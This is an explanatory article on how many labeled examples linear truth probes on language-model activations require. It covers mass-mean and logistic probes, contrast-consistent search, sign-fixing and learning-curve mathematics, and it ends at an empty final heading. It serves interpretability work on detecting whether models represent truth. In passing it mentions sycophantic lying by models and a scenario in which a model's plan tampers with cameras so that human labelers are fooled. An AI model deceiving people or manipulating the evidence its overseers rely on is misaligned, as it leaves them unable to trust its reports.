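# How many labeled examples a linear truth probe needs

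## Truth probes and what counts as a label

A linear truth probe is a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to score whether the text the model has just processed is true. Researchers use these probes to test whether a model represents the difference between true and false statements, and whether that representation stays accurate when the model's own output is false. Each probe uses a direction in the space of the model's internal states. Researchers usually find this direction using labels, which are judgments that particular statements are true or false.

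According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, and Azaria and Mitchell later trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to neuroscience, where researchers apply linear classifiers to brain scans to decode what information a brain represents at a given moment. Language models are easier to probe than brains because anyone who runs one on their own hardware can record the exact activity of every artificial neuron.

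### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits a true statement such as "The city of Paris is in France", or a false one such as "The city of Paris is in Australia", into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and represents each token by a long list of numbers. The model's layers run one after another, and each layer updates these lists. The list for one token after one layer is called an activation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as its main model. This model has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers, so an activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

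Poulis and colleagues record the activation at the full stop, the last token of the statement. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so this activation can contain information from the whole statement.

A linear probe is a list of 4,096 weights, *w*. To score a statement, one takes its activation *h*, subtracts the average activation μ of the training statements, multiplies each remaining number by the matching weight and adds up the products:

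*s* = *w* · (*h* − μ)

Geometrically, *w* is a direction and *s* measures how far along it the activation lies. If true statements fall toward one end and false statements toward the other, *w* is a truth direction. The sign of *w* determines which end means "true", so reversing the sign of every weight keeps the same line but swaps its ends. The probe classifies a statement as "true" if its score is above a threshold and "false" if it is below. A logistic probe also uses the function 1/(1 + e^−*s*) to convert the score to a number between 0 and 1, which is treated as the probability that the statement is true. A score of 0 gives a probability of one half, so 0 is the natural threshold.

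Several methods can find *w*. Logistic regression adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels. A mass-mean probe subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses contrast pairs that answer the same question both ways, such as "Is the city of Paris in France? Yes" and "Is the city of Paris in France? No." Exactly one of the two texts is true, and a person can write the pair without knowing which. CCS looks for a direction that gives the two texts in each pair opposite, confident answers.

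"Truth" has a narrow meaning in most of this work. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) restrict it to the factual correctness of simple, uncontroversial statements. The Paris example comes from their template "The city of [city] is in [country]". They set aside deception and obedience to instructions, and they acknowledge that their statements cannot separate truth from closely related properties such as being commonly believed. The labels have the same ambiguity, because a person who marks a statement true is recording a belief about it, and on easy geography the belief matches the fact.

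### Accuracy, AUROC and transfer

Suppose a probe gives two true statements scores of 3.1 and 2.4, and two false ones scores of 1.2 and 0.5. With the threshold at 0, it classifies all four as true, so its accuracy, the share of classifications that match the labels, is 50%. Moving the threshold to 1.8 raises accuracy to 100% without changing the probe's direction.

Researchers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to judge the direction separately from the threshold. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the example, the true statement scores higher in all four true-false pairs, and the AUROC is 1. Reversing the direction changes the scores to −3.1, −2.4, −1.2 and −0.5, so the false statement scores higher in every pair and the AUROC falls to 0. An AUROC near 0 therefore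 indicates that the direction separates true from false well but has the wrong sign, which a handful of labels could correct. Flipping the sign doesn't help when the AUROC is near 0.5. AUROC also doesn't measure how hard it is to set the threshold that a working detector needs, which takes either labels or an assumption, such as that half of the statements are true.

Both measures depend on which statements are in the test set. Poulis and colleagues divide 1,594 statements about cities into 1,116 for training and 478 for testing. The test statements are new but share the topic and form of the training statements, so they count here as the same kind of statement. Transfer accuracy is accuracy on kinds of statement absent from the training set. Marks and Tegmark report both measures. They train on a random 80% of one dataset, then test on the remaining 20% and on every other dataset in full,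 including those with negated statements, Spanish-English translations and comparisons of numbers.

The two figures can be very different. Marks and Tegmark raise the possibility that a direction tracks how closely a city and a country are associated. Such a direction would give "The city of Paris is in France" a high score and "The city of Paris is in Australia" a low one, and it would look perfect on every new statement of that form. But it would also give a low score to "The city of Paris is not in Australia", which is true. Adding a thousand more affirmative statements to the training set would not expose the mistake. Because of failures on negation, *Probing and Steering* (the 2026 study of safety-relevant behaviours) gives transfer priority over accuracy on the training kind. Kinds of statement can also differ by much more than a "not", and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026)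 includes tests of probes trained on one type of truth on other types and on sycophantic lying.

A learning curve plots accuracy on unseen statements against the number of training labels. Accuracy from a small training set can be unusually high or low by chance, so each point should average over many random draws. Burns and colleagues draw their training examples 32 times at each size, starting at one and doubling. However, the horizontal axis of their CCS curve counts unlabeled contrast pairs. Reading it as a count of labels would lead to a wrong comparison with logistic regression, which needs a label for every example.

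### The four uses of labels

The most visible use of labels is to fit the probe's direction. The activation for "The city of Paris is in France" is labeled "true", the activation for "The city of Paris is in Australia" is labeled "false", and fitting adjusts the probe's weights to match these labels. When researchers call a method unsupervised, they usually mean that it uses no labels at this step. They may still use labels to set the direction's sign, choose the settings and test the result.

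The CCS objective does not specify which end of the direction is true, so determining the sign requires outside information. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, use a labeled validation set held out from training and reverse the probe's weights if its AUROC on that set is below 0.5. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) describes an alternative for a related unsupervised probe, whose orientation would otherwise be random. The method starts with a short round of ordinary training on either the activations of the answer words or a few labeled examples from the prompt, then runs the unsupervised search.

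Choosing a probe's settings also uses labels, though less visibly. In a model with 32 layers, researchers have to choose which layer to probe. Mallen and colleagues choose the earliest layer whose validation AUROC exceeds 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best layer scores 0.90, they choose the earliest layer that scores at least 0.88. Other researchers compare, at each layer, the spread between the true and false groups with the spread within them, which also requires labels. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also uses labeled training data to set the strength of regularization, a penalty that keeps a logistic probe's weights small.

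Choosing a prompt can require labels even when the method is nominally unsupervised. For their learning curve, Burns and colleagues train CCS with a single prompt for each dataset and model. They choose the prompt on which the model's direct answers are most accurate, and measuring that accuracy requires labels. They make some other choices without labels. For encoder-decoder models, for example, they use whichever of the encoder and decoder generally does better on the unsupervised objective.

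Researchers in few-shot learning, the study of how models learn a task from a handful of examples, disputed whether such labels belong in the total. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argue that they do, and they count every example that helped to decide any aspect of learning, including the prompt and the training objective. Their reasoning seems sound, because a researcher who holds a large labeled validation set could have trained on it. The fair comparison is therefore with a method that has the same total number of labels. *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters* (2021) points out that "K-shot" experiments commonly draw K examples per class for training and another K per class for development, so a "16-shot" result with two classes uses 64 labels.

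The remaining use of labels is testing. Test labels don't change the probe, so it makes sense to report them separately from the labels used to produce it, but only if nobody acts on the test result. Burns and colleagues try both signs on the test set and report the higher accuracy, so the same labels are used both to choose the sign and to measure accuracy, and the reported accuracy can't be below 50%. On their usual test set of 400 examples the distortion is small, since a probe that guessed at random would average about 52%. With ten test examples, it would average about 62%.

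In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) use labels in all of these ways except fitting. They train CCS without labels, choose the layer where it performs best on a dataset of school mathematics problems, choose the orientation that gives the higher AUROC, and evaluate it against ground truth. They acknowledge that the test labels would not exist for tasks beyond human ability.

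### Why the count matters

Labeled statements about cities take almost no effort to produce. Marks and Tegmark generate theirs from a public list of world cities, with one true and one false statement per city, and could have generated thousands more. If probes only had to classify claims like these, there would be little reason to use fewer labels.

Probes that need few labels are of interest because there are some claims people cannot judge. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that the recording looks fine whatever has happened. A person who labels outcomes from the recording will label those cases wrongly, although the model's internal state may contain the information needed to correct the mistake. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*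 (2025) includes a more ordinary example, a gender-prediction task on which pretrained models far surpass people. The human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test set, so checking them for contradictions would not have revealed their low accuracy.

Errors of this kind do not average out. If labelers mistake persuasive statements for true ones, a probe that fits ten thousand of their judgments will approach a direction for persuasiveness, and more labels will bring it closer. One response is to label only statements people can judge and hope that the direction transfers to the others. Mallen and colleagues simulate this situation by training on the easiest quarter of a dataset and testing on the hardest quarter. Another response is to find the direction with an unsupervised search and then ask people for as few judgments as possible. When a method needs fewer judgments,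 people can take more care over each one, and researchers can more easily restrict them to statements beyond reasonable doubt.

Needing few labels helps because researchers can choose statements that people are likely to judge correctly. Having few labels doesn't by itself protect a probe from labeling errors. One wrong label among five does far more damage than one among five hundred, and five labels on questions that people get wrong are worse than five hundred on questions they get right.

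### Sign, choice and fitting

A claim that a probe "needs ten labels" can mean three quite different things.

Labels may be needed to determine a probe's sign. In this case, a line in activation space along which true and false statements separate is already known, and labels are needed only to tell which end is true. There are two possibilities, so one reliable label could be enough if the separation were perfect.

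A label may be used to choose among candidate directions. An unsupervised search can return several directions that satisfy its objective about equally well. One might track truth, while another tracks whether a statement agrees with a character in the prompt, a feature that Canavan and colleagues discuss as a rival to truth. A label helps only if the candidates classify the labeled statement differently. Each label is a yes-or-no answer, so picking one of eight candidates with known signs generally takes at least three labels, even if every label is correct and eliminates half of the remaining candidates.

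The question may instead be how many labels it takes to fit a direction from scratch, where the labels must determine thousands of weights. There is no short list of possibilities to eliminate, and the number of labels needed depends on how far apart the true and false activations are and how much they vary for reasons unrelated to truth.

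## Fitting a direction from labels alone

To fit a direction from labels alone, researchers mostly use logistic regression or a mass-mean probe. Both take *n* labeled activations and return one weight per dimension.

Logistic regression penalizes scores that disagree with the labels. Let *y* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let *h* be an activation after subtraction of the training average, so that the score is *s* = *w* · *h*. The logistic loss for that statement is

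log(1 + e^(−*ys*))

A true statement with a score of 3 has a loss of 0.05, one with a score of 0 has 0.69, and one with a score of −3 has 3.05. Training adjusts *w* to minimize the total loss. Most implementations add an L2 penalty, (λ/2)|*w*|², where |*w*|² is the sum of the squared weights. A larger λ keeps the weights smaller.

A mass-mean probe needs no search. Its direction is

*w* = *m*₊ − *m*₋

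where *m*₊ is the average activation of the labeled true statements and *m*₋ that of the false ones. Centering matters here too. As *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* points out, raw mass-mean scores do not center on zero, so 0 is a poor threshold for them.

### Perfect accuracy on the training statements

A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 weights and a threshold. Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 statements by tossing a coin. Requiring each statement to score exactly +1 or −1 relative to the threshold, depending on its label, gives 1,000 equations in 4,097 unknowns. These equations are sure to have a solution unless one statement's activation vector happens to be an exact weighted sum of the others. The probe can therefore match all 1,000 training labels even though they are unrelated to whether the statements are true.

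Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. If *n* points lie in general position in *d* dimensions (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), the number of ways a flat boundary can divide them into two labeled groups is

2 × [C(*n*−1, 0) + C(*n*−1, 1) + … + C(*n*−1, *d*)]

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Three points in a plane have eight possible labelings, and a straight line can produce all of them. Four points at the corners of a square have sixteen, and a line can produce fourteen, failing only when opposite corners share a label. In 4,096 dimensions, a boundary can produce every labeling of up to 4,097 points, and still half of all labelings of 8,194 points.

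*Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (Wang and Thrampoulidis, 2020) proves a related result for two classes with normally distributed noise. When the number of dimensions exceeds the number of labels by more than two, then with high probability a linear classifier can fit the labels exactly.

Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that a probe detects truth. Accuracy on held-out statements is much better evidence. As a control, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced Llama-3.1-8B's trained weights with random ones, fitted probes to 70% of a set of statements about animals and tested them on the rest. With random weights, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.50 and the mass-mean probe 0.58, while both reached 1.0 on the trained model.

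Logistic regression without a penalty also has no solution when the data are separable. If some *w* classifies every training statement correctly, doubling *w* doubles every score and lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. Wang and Thrampoulidis describe how, as training continues, the weights keep growing while their direction settles on the maximum-margin separator, the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups. Many other directions fit the labels equally well, and the training procedure and the penalty determine which one the researcher gets.

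### What a strong penalty does

At the minimum of the penalized loss, the weights satisfy

λ*w* = *p*₁*y*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*y*₂*h*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*y*ₙ*h*ₙ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to the wrong answer for statement *i*. The direction is a weighted sum of the training activations, with a minus sign on the false ones. Under a weak penalty the probe becomes confident, *p*ᵢ falls close to 0 for easy statements, and the few statements near the boundary determine the direction.

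Under a very strong penalty all the weights are tiny, every score is close to 0 and every *p*ᵢ is close to one half. All the statements then count equally. With *n*/2 true statements and *n*/2 false ones, the sum becomes

*w* ≈ (*n*/4λ)(*m*₊ − *m*₋)

This is the mass-mean direction multiplied by a small number. The probabilities are all too close to 0.5 to be useful as probabilities, but the probe ranks statements in the same order as a mass-mean probe. If the classes are unequal in size, the result still holds if the researcher subtracts the overall average or lets the threshold adjust freely.

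The two methods are therefore ends of one range, set by the penalty strength. In theory, the mass-mean end works better when noise is equally large in every direction. Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification*, prove that averaging the activations of each class is the best possible method for equally common Gaussian classes with such noise. They also note that it classifies exactly like least-squares regression with an infinite penalty. Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Regularization in Classification of High-dimensional Noisy Gaussian Mixture*, found that an infinite penalty was optimal for two balanced Gaussian clouds at every ratio of labels to dimensions, with either of two common loss functions.

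The best penalty also depends on how evenly the noise is spread across directions. Wang and Thrampoulidis simulated 100 labels in 200 dimensions, keeping the total noise fixed while concentrating more of it in one direction. As the penalty grew, the error kept falling when the noise was even, but fell and then rose when one direction held much of the noise. In other cases, with many more dimensions than labels, they found that the error was lowest with no penalty. The best penalty can also change when the data aren't normally distributed. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) tracks the best penalty for clouds in which extreme values are common, and recovers the Gaussian result as a limiting case.

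### When another feature overlaps with truth

Marks and Tegmark use uneven noise to explain why logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model represents truth. They imagine a second feature that varies independently of truth but whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction.

Suppose activations have two dimensions, with truth moving an activation to (1, 0) and falsehood moving it to (−1, 0). A second feature then adds −2, 0 or 2 times the vector (1, 1), equally often for both classes. The true activations are (−1, −2), (1, 0) and (3, 2), and the false ones are (−3, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 2).

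The difference of the means points along (1, 0), exactly the direction of truth. But scores along it are −1, 1 and 3 for the true statements and −3, −1 and 1 for the false ones, so a threshold of 0 misclassifies two of the six. The direction (1, −1) gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1. It is at right angles to the second feature, so that feature doesn't affect the score. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches this direction because it has the maximum margin.

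The direction (1, −1) is better for classifying these statements but worse for changing an activation from false to true, because moving along it also changes the amount of the second feature. Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding each probe's direction to activations in LLaMA-2-13B and measuring how much this shifted the model toward treating false Spanish-English translations as true. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete change. After training on city statements, the mass-mean direction scored 0.77 and the logistic direction 0.13. In LLaMA-2-70B, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

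To keep the mean difference and still classify well, Marks and Tegmark add a correction:

*w* = Σ⁻¹(*m*₊ − *m*₋)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how each pair of dimensions varies together after subtracting each class's mean. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot regardless of truth. In the example, this turns (1, 0) into (1, −1), once a little added noise makes Σ invertible. The corrected probe is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936.

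Logistic regression reaches the same direction when data are unlimited and both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. If the class means are +μ and −μ and the classes are equally common, the logarithm of the odds that a statement is true is 2μ · Σ⁻¹*h*. This is a linear score with weights proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, and Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds it. (The scoring formula earlier used μ for the overall average. Centering has moved that average to zero, and from here on μ is half the difference between the class means.)

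With few labels, the correction is hard to compute. In 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. An estimate from *n* labeled statements captures variation in at most *n* − 2 directions, so it can't be inverted unless there are more labels than dimensions. A common remedy is to add a constant to the matrix's diagonal. A very large constant outweighs the covariance and gives the plain mass-mean direction, while a small one gives nearly the full correction.

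The covariance correction also depends on the kind of statement used to compute it. Marks and Tegmark apply it only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, and otherwise use the plain mean difference. A covariance matrix computed from sentences about cities may not accurately describe how activations vary across sentences about numbers.

### A learning curve for the simplest case

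The effect of having few labels is easiest to calculate when the noise is equal in every direction. Suppose activations for true statements scatter around +μ and those for false statements around −μ, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1 in each of *d* dimensions. Suppose also that the two classes are equally common and that their midpoint is known to be zero.

Multiplying every training activation by its label turns a false activation near −μ into one near +μ, so all *n* activations become noisy measurements of μ. If the classes are balanced, the average of these measurements is half the mass-mean direction, which gives the same classifications as the full direction. Averaging reduces the noise variance in each dimension from 1 to 1/*n*, so the squared length of the error over *d* dimensions is about *d*/*n*.

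Wang and Thrampoulidis give the accuracy of any direction *w* on Gaussian classes as Φ(*w* · μ / √(*w* · Σ*w*)), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. With even noise, Σ*w* is just *w*, and the denominator is the length of *w*. The error in the estimate is nearly at right angles to μ when *d* is large, so *w* · μ is about |μ|² and the squared length of *w* is about |μ|² + *d*/*n*. The learning curve is therefore

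accuracy ≈ Φ(|μ|² / √(|μ|² + *d*/*n*))

Lelarge and Miolane (2019), in *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting*, derive the same curve in different units. They also prove that no other method using the same labels does better in this model when *n* and *d* are both large.

As *n* grows, *d*/*n* vanishes and accuracy approaches Φ(|μ|), the ceiling that even a perfectly known direction cannot exceed. For |μ| = 2 the ceiling is 0.977, and the curve has these values:

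| Labels | *d* = 100 | *d* = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The separation between the classes is the same in both columns. Ten labels are nearly useless in 4,096 dimensions because the estimation error has a squared length of about 410, against 4 for the truth direction. The error shrinks to the same length as the truth direction when *n* = *d*/|μ|², which is 25 labels for 100 dimensions and 1,024 labels for 4,096. Accuracy at that point is 0.92.

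Below that number of labels, the separation between the classes matters more than the dimension. The accuracy is then roughly Φ(|μ|²√(*n*/*d*)), so halving |μ| requires about sixteen times as many labels for the same accuracy. Wang and Thrampoulidis obtain the same fourth-power dependence in their error bounds when the signal is weak relative to *d*/*n*.

### Where real activations depart from the model

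Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so it would be wrong to use 4,096 for *d* simply because each activation has 4,096 numbers. If *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on are the noise variances along the natural axes of the noise, the mass-mean curve becomes

accuracy ≈ Φ(|μ|² / √(μ · Σμ + (*v*₁² + *v*₂² + …)/*n*))

When the noise along the truth direction has variance 1, the sum *v*₁² + *v*₂² + … replaces *d* as the effective dimension. Directions with almost no variance add almost nothing to this sum, so a 4,096-dimensional activation can behave as if it had 100 dimensions. A direction with ten times the usual variance counts as a hundred directions, because it adds ten times as much error to the estimated mean and ten times as much spread to each new activation.

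This also explains why some research treats high dimensionality as helpful. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) applies a geometric theory of few-shot learning to neural networks that solve visual puzzles. It lists three changes that improve generalization: a larger distance between class centers, less overlap between signal and noise, and higher dimensionality. Spreading a fixed total variance over more directions helps. A total of 100 spread evenly over 100 directions gives a sum of squared variances of 100, while the same total spread evenly over 10 directions gives 1,000. Adding noisy directions without reducing the noise in the old ones has the opposite effect, as the table shows.

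*Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) separates error that more training examples can remove from error that they cannot. Noise along the signal is the second type, and it appears in the formula above as the term μ · Σμ, which does not shrink as *n* grows. When noise overlaps with the truth direction, a mass-mean probe therefore has a lower maximum accuracy than a covariance-corrected probe, however many labels it has.

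The curve also assumes that the noise is Gaussian, but activations from templated sentences can form clusters. When Marks and Tegmark recorded activations at the last word of a statement rather than at the full stop, they sometimes found separate clusters for statements, true or false, that ended in words such as "China". Ten training labels might miss most of these clusters, and the result would then depend heavily on which statements the researcher labeled.

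The midpoint between the classes is usually unknown as well. In this model, estimating it from the same balanced labels lowers accuracy only slightly, for example from about 0.86 to 0.85 with 10 labels and 100 dimensions. An unbalanced sample can lower accuracy more, because the overall average moves toward the larger class and shifts the threshold in the same direction.

Random labeling mistakes reduce the effective number of labels. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the average of the relabeled activations shrinks from μ to 0.8μ while the noise stays about the same, so a hundred such labels are about as useful as 64 correct ones. This calculation doesn't cover mistakes that follow a pattern. The curve also doesn't describe transfer accuracy, because it assumes that test statements have the same means and noise as the training statements.

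### What unlabeled statements can supply

Unlabeled statements are easy to collect, and a researcher can use them to center the data. If true and false statements are equally common in a large unlabeled collection, its average activation is close to the midpoint between the class means. The researcher can subtract this average from the activations and use the labels only to fit the direction.

A researcher can also compute a covariance matrix from unlabeled examples, but only the total covariance, which includes the spread between the two classes. For balanced classes with true mean difference δ = 2μ, the total covariance equals the within-class covariance Σ plus ¼δδᵀ. Multiplying this total by Σ⁻¹δ gives a positive multiple of δ, so multiplying δ by the inverse of the total covariance gives a vector in the same direction as Σ⁻¹δ, differing only in length. In principle, the covariance correction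 therefore needs no labels beyond those used to estimate the mean difference.

This equality holds for the true mean difference but not for a noisy estimate of it, so it can be misleading when there are few labels. In the even-noise case with |μ| = 2, the total variance is 5 along the truth direction and 1 in every other direction. Multiplying by the inverse of the total covariance therefore divides the truth component of the estimate by 5 and leaves the estimation error in the other directions unchanged. With 10 labels and 100 dimensions, this lowers accuracy from 0.86 to 0.60. The correction helps only if it removes more interference than signal.

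Because of that extra variance along the truth direction, unlabeled data can also contain information about the direction. Lelarge and Miolane calculate how much this adds to a partly labeled dataset. Unlabeled data add almost nothing when the classes overlap heavily, but when they overlap little, an unsupervised method finds the direction almost as well as one that has every label, though it can't determine the sign. Combining labeled and unlabeled data clearly beats using either alone only in a narrow range of overlap.

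### Why pairs reduce the noise

A researcher can also remove noise by choosing which statements to label. An activation for "The city of Paris is in France" contains information about Paris, the sentence template and many other things besides truth. If the true statements in a small sample mention different cities from the false ones, the difference between the two groups' mean activations includes a difference between cities.

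Matched pairs remove much of this. We can write the true member of a pair as *c* + μ + noise and the false member as *c* − μ + noise, where *c* is everything the two share. Subtracting the false member from the true one removes *c* exactly and leaves 2μ plus the remaining noise. The mass-mean direction is the average of these differences, so *Probing and Steering* computes its directions from pairs.

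If 90% of the noise variance is shared by both members of a pair, pairing reduces the estimation error from *d*/*n* to a tenth of that. In the 4,096-dimensional example, 50 pairs would then give an accuracy of 0.92, the same as 1,000 unpaired statements. When exactly one member of each pair is true, a single judgment labels both, so the 50 pairs need only 50 judgments. Pairing does not raise the ceiling on accuracy, because the content still adds noise to the score of each new, unpaired statement.

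Pairing cancels only what the two members share. In Marks and Tegmark's city pairs, the two statements name different countries. To keep any country from appearing mostly in true statements, they sample each false country in proportion to how often it appears in the true ones. This balances the countries across the whole dataset, but a sample of ten pairs may still be uneven. Similarly, when contrast pairs end in "Yes" and "No" and "Yes" is correct in every labeled pair, the mean difference includes the difference between the two words. Using equal numbers of pairs with each correct answer cancels it.

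### Generative and discriminative classifiers

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) makes an influential comparison that seems to favor mass-mean probes when labels are few. It compares naive Bayes with logistic regression, a discriminative classifier, which models only how the label depends on the data. Naive Bayes is a generative classifier, which models how the data in each class are distributed and infers the label from that. It treats the dimensions as independent within each class.

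"On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers" (Ng and Jordan, 2001) proves that with unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate as naive Bayes, because it converges to the best linear classifier. To get close to that limit, it needs a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions *d*. Naive Bayes can get close to its own limit, which may be worse, with a number proportional to the logarithm of *d*. In tests on 15 standard datasets, averaged over 1,000 random splits, naive Bayes generally did better with few examples, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as more were added. The exceptions were mostly small datasets with too few examples for logistic regression to catch up.

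The logarithm comes from estimating each dimension separately. The chance that any one estimated mean is off by more than a fixed amount falls exponentially with the number of examples, so about log *d* examples are enough to make all *d* estimates accurate at once. Small errors in *d* dimensions could still add up to a large error in the score, so Ng and Jordan assume that a fixed share of the dimensions differ between the classes by at least a fixed amount, which makes the evidence grow with *d* as well.

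This condition explains why Ng and Jordan's result is compatible with the learning curve above, in which the required number of labels grows in proportion to *d*. That curve fixes |μ| at 2 for every *d*. If the class means are instead +0.1 and −0.1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, |μ|² is about 41, and the formula gives an accuracy of 0.97 from ten labels, compared with 0.58 when |μ| is 2. Their logarithmic growth applies to truth probes only if the total separation is large compared with the effective dimension, which can't be determined from the number of dimensions alone.

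Neither probe exactly matches the classifiers in their proof. For continuous data, their version of naive Bayes divides the mean difference in each dimension by that dimension's variance, but a mass-mean probe does not. The two agree when all the variances are equal. They are also close when a researcher first rescales each dimension to unit variance, as *Probing and Steering* does before logistic regression. With a strong L2 penalty, logistic regression on the rescaled data gives nearly the naive Bayes direction.

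In their experiments, Ng and Jordan used logistic regression without a penalty, and when the training data were separable, they picked a separating boundary at random. They treat regularization as a change of model that lies mostly outside their analysis. With few labels, a truth probe's training data are almost always separable, so a penalized logistic probe should do better than their comparison suggests.

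Ng and Jordan's result doesn't extend to the covariance-corrected probe either. They note that an estimated full covariance matrix has no inverse when there are too few examples, so the fully corrected method can't learn much faster than logistic regression. They contrast their findings with a 1975 analysis by Bradley Efron, who allowed a full covariance matrix and found that logistic regression used data somewhat less efficiently than discriminant analysis when the data were Gaussian.

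Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, repeated the experiments and added the full-covariance method. On the eight continuous datasets, which had 6 to 60 features, the full-covariance method did worse than the diagonal version with small training sets and better with large ones. They concluded that the two-stage pattern might not be reliable in general, and that no theoretically correct rule exists for choosing between generative and discriminative methods on real data. They plotted results only for training sets with more examples than features.

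Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied a setting closer to truth probes in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*. They extended the theory to many classes and to the logistic loss that people use in practice, then trained naive Bayes and logistic regression on the fixed internal features of pretrained image models. Naive Bayes approached its own limit faster in every setting. But only the models pretrained with human labels showed a crossover, where naive Bayes did better with few examples and logistic regression did better with many. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, without such labels, so these experiments are only weak evidence that truth probes would show the same crossover.

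## Finding a direction without labels and fixing its sign with a few

Lelarge and Miolane's result suggests that if true and false activations overlap little, unlabeled data are enough to find the direction that separates them, and labels are needed only to determine its sign. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) attempts to find such a direction in language models, using contrast pairs in place of labels.

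### The steps of the search

The two texts in a contrast pair usually end in "Yes" and "No", but any two mutually exclusive answers work. Burns and colleagues use "positive" and "negative" for product and film reviews. The language model processes both texts, and the researcher records the activation at the last token of each, *h*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *h*⁻ for the "No" text.

The most obvious reason these two activations differ is that the texts end in different words. To remove this effect, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation, which centers both groups on zero. Much of the remaining difference between *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ should come from one text being true and the other false.

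A linear probe then gives each activation the score *w* · *h* + *b*, where *b* is a constant that shifts the threshold, and converts it to a number *p* between 0 and 1 with the same function as a logistic probe. Training minimizes the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = (*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)²

confidence loss = (the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻)²

Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" text 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2. The consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to every text would be perfectly consistent, but its confidence loss would be 0.25. One that gave 0 to every text would have no confidence loss but a consistency loss of 1. The total is close to zero only if one text scores near 1 and the other near 0.

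The outcome of training depends on the probe's random initial weights, so Burns and colleagues train it ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels. To answer a new question, they average *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ and predict "Yes" if the average exceeds 0.5.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, show that this prediction rule reduces to

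*w* · (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻) > 0

The constant *b* drops out, and only the difference between the two texts' activations matters. CCS can therefore answer questions correctly even when no single threshold separates the true texts from the false ones. Fry and colleagues also advise against treating the outputs as probabilities. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the probe's outputs were much closer to 0 or 1 on activations from the encoder of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, than on those from its decoder, but accuracy was 52% on the encoder and 98% on the decoder.

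### What the confidence loss does

Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss to rule out the probe that always outputs 0.5, but it also improves accuracy in another way. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found this by removing each loss in turn on five datasets where CCS with Llama-2-7b was 87% to 100% accurate. With the confidence loss alone, average accuracy was still 81% to 100%. With the consistency loss alone, it fell to between 60% and 70%, and it stayed low when they blocked the 0.5 solution by other means.

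Their explanation is that activations hardly vary along many directions. On such a direction, both texts in a pair score close to zero, so their scores sum to about zero whatever the texts mean, and the consistency loss is tiny. The confidence loss steers the search toward directions with high variation. Because the texts in a contrast pair differ in little besides their truth, truth is often one of those directions.

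Schouten and Bloem replace the two losses with a search for a direction along which *h*⁺ + *h*⁻ varies much less than the individual activations do. This is an eigenvalue problem, which a computer can solve exactly without random starts. On the datasets where CCS gave the same accuracy every time, their method matched it almost exactly.

### Why the sign stays open

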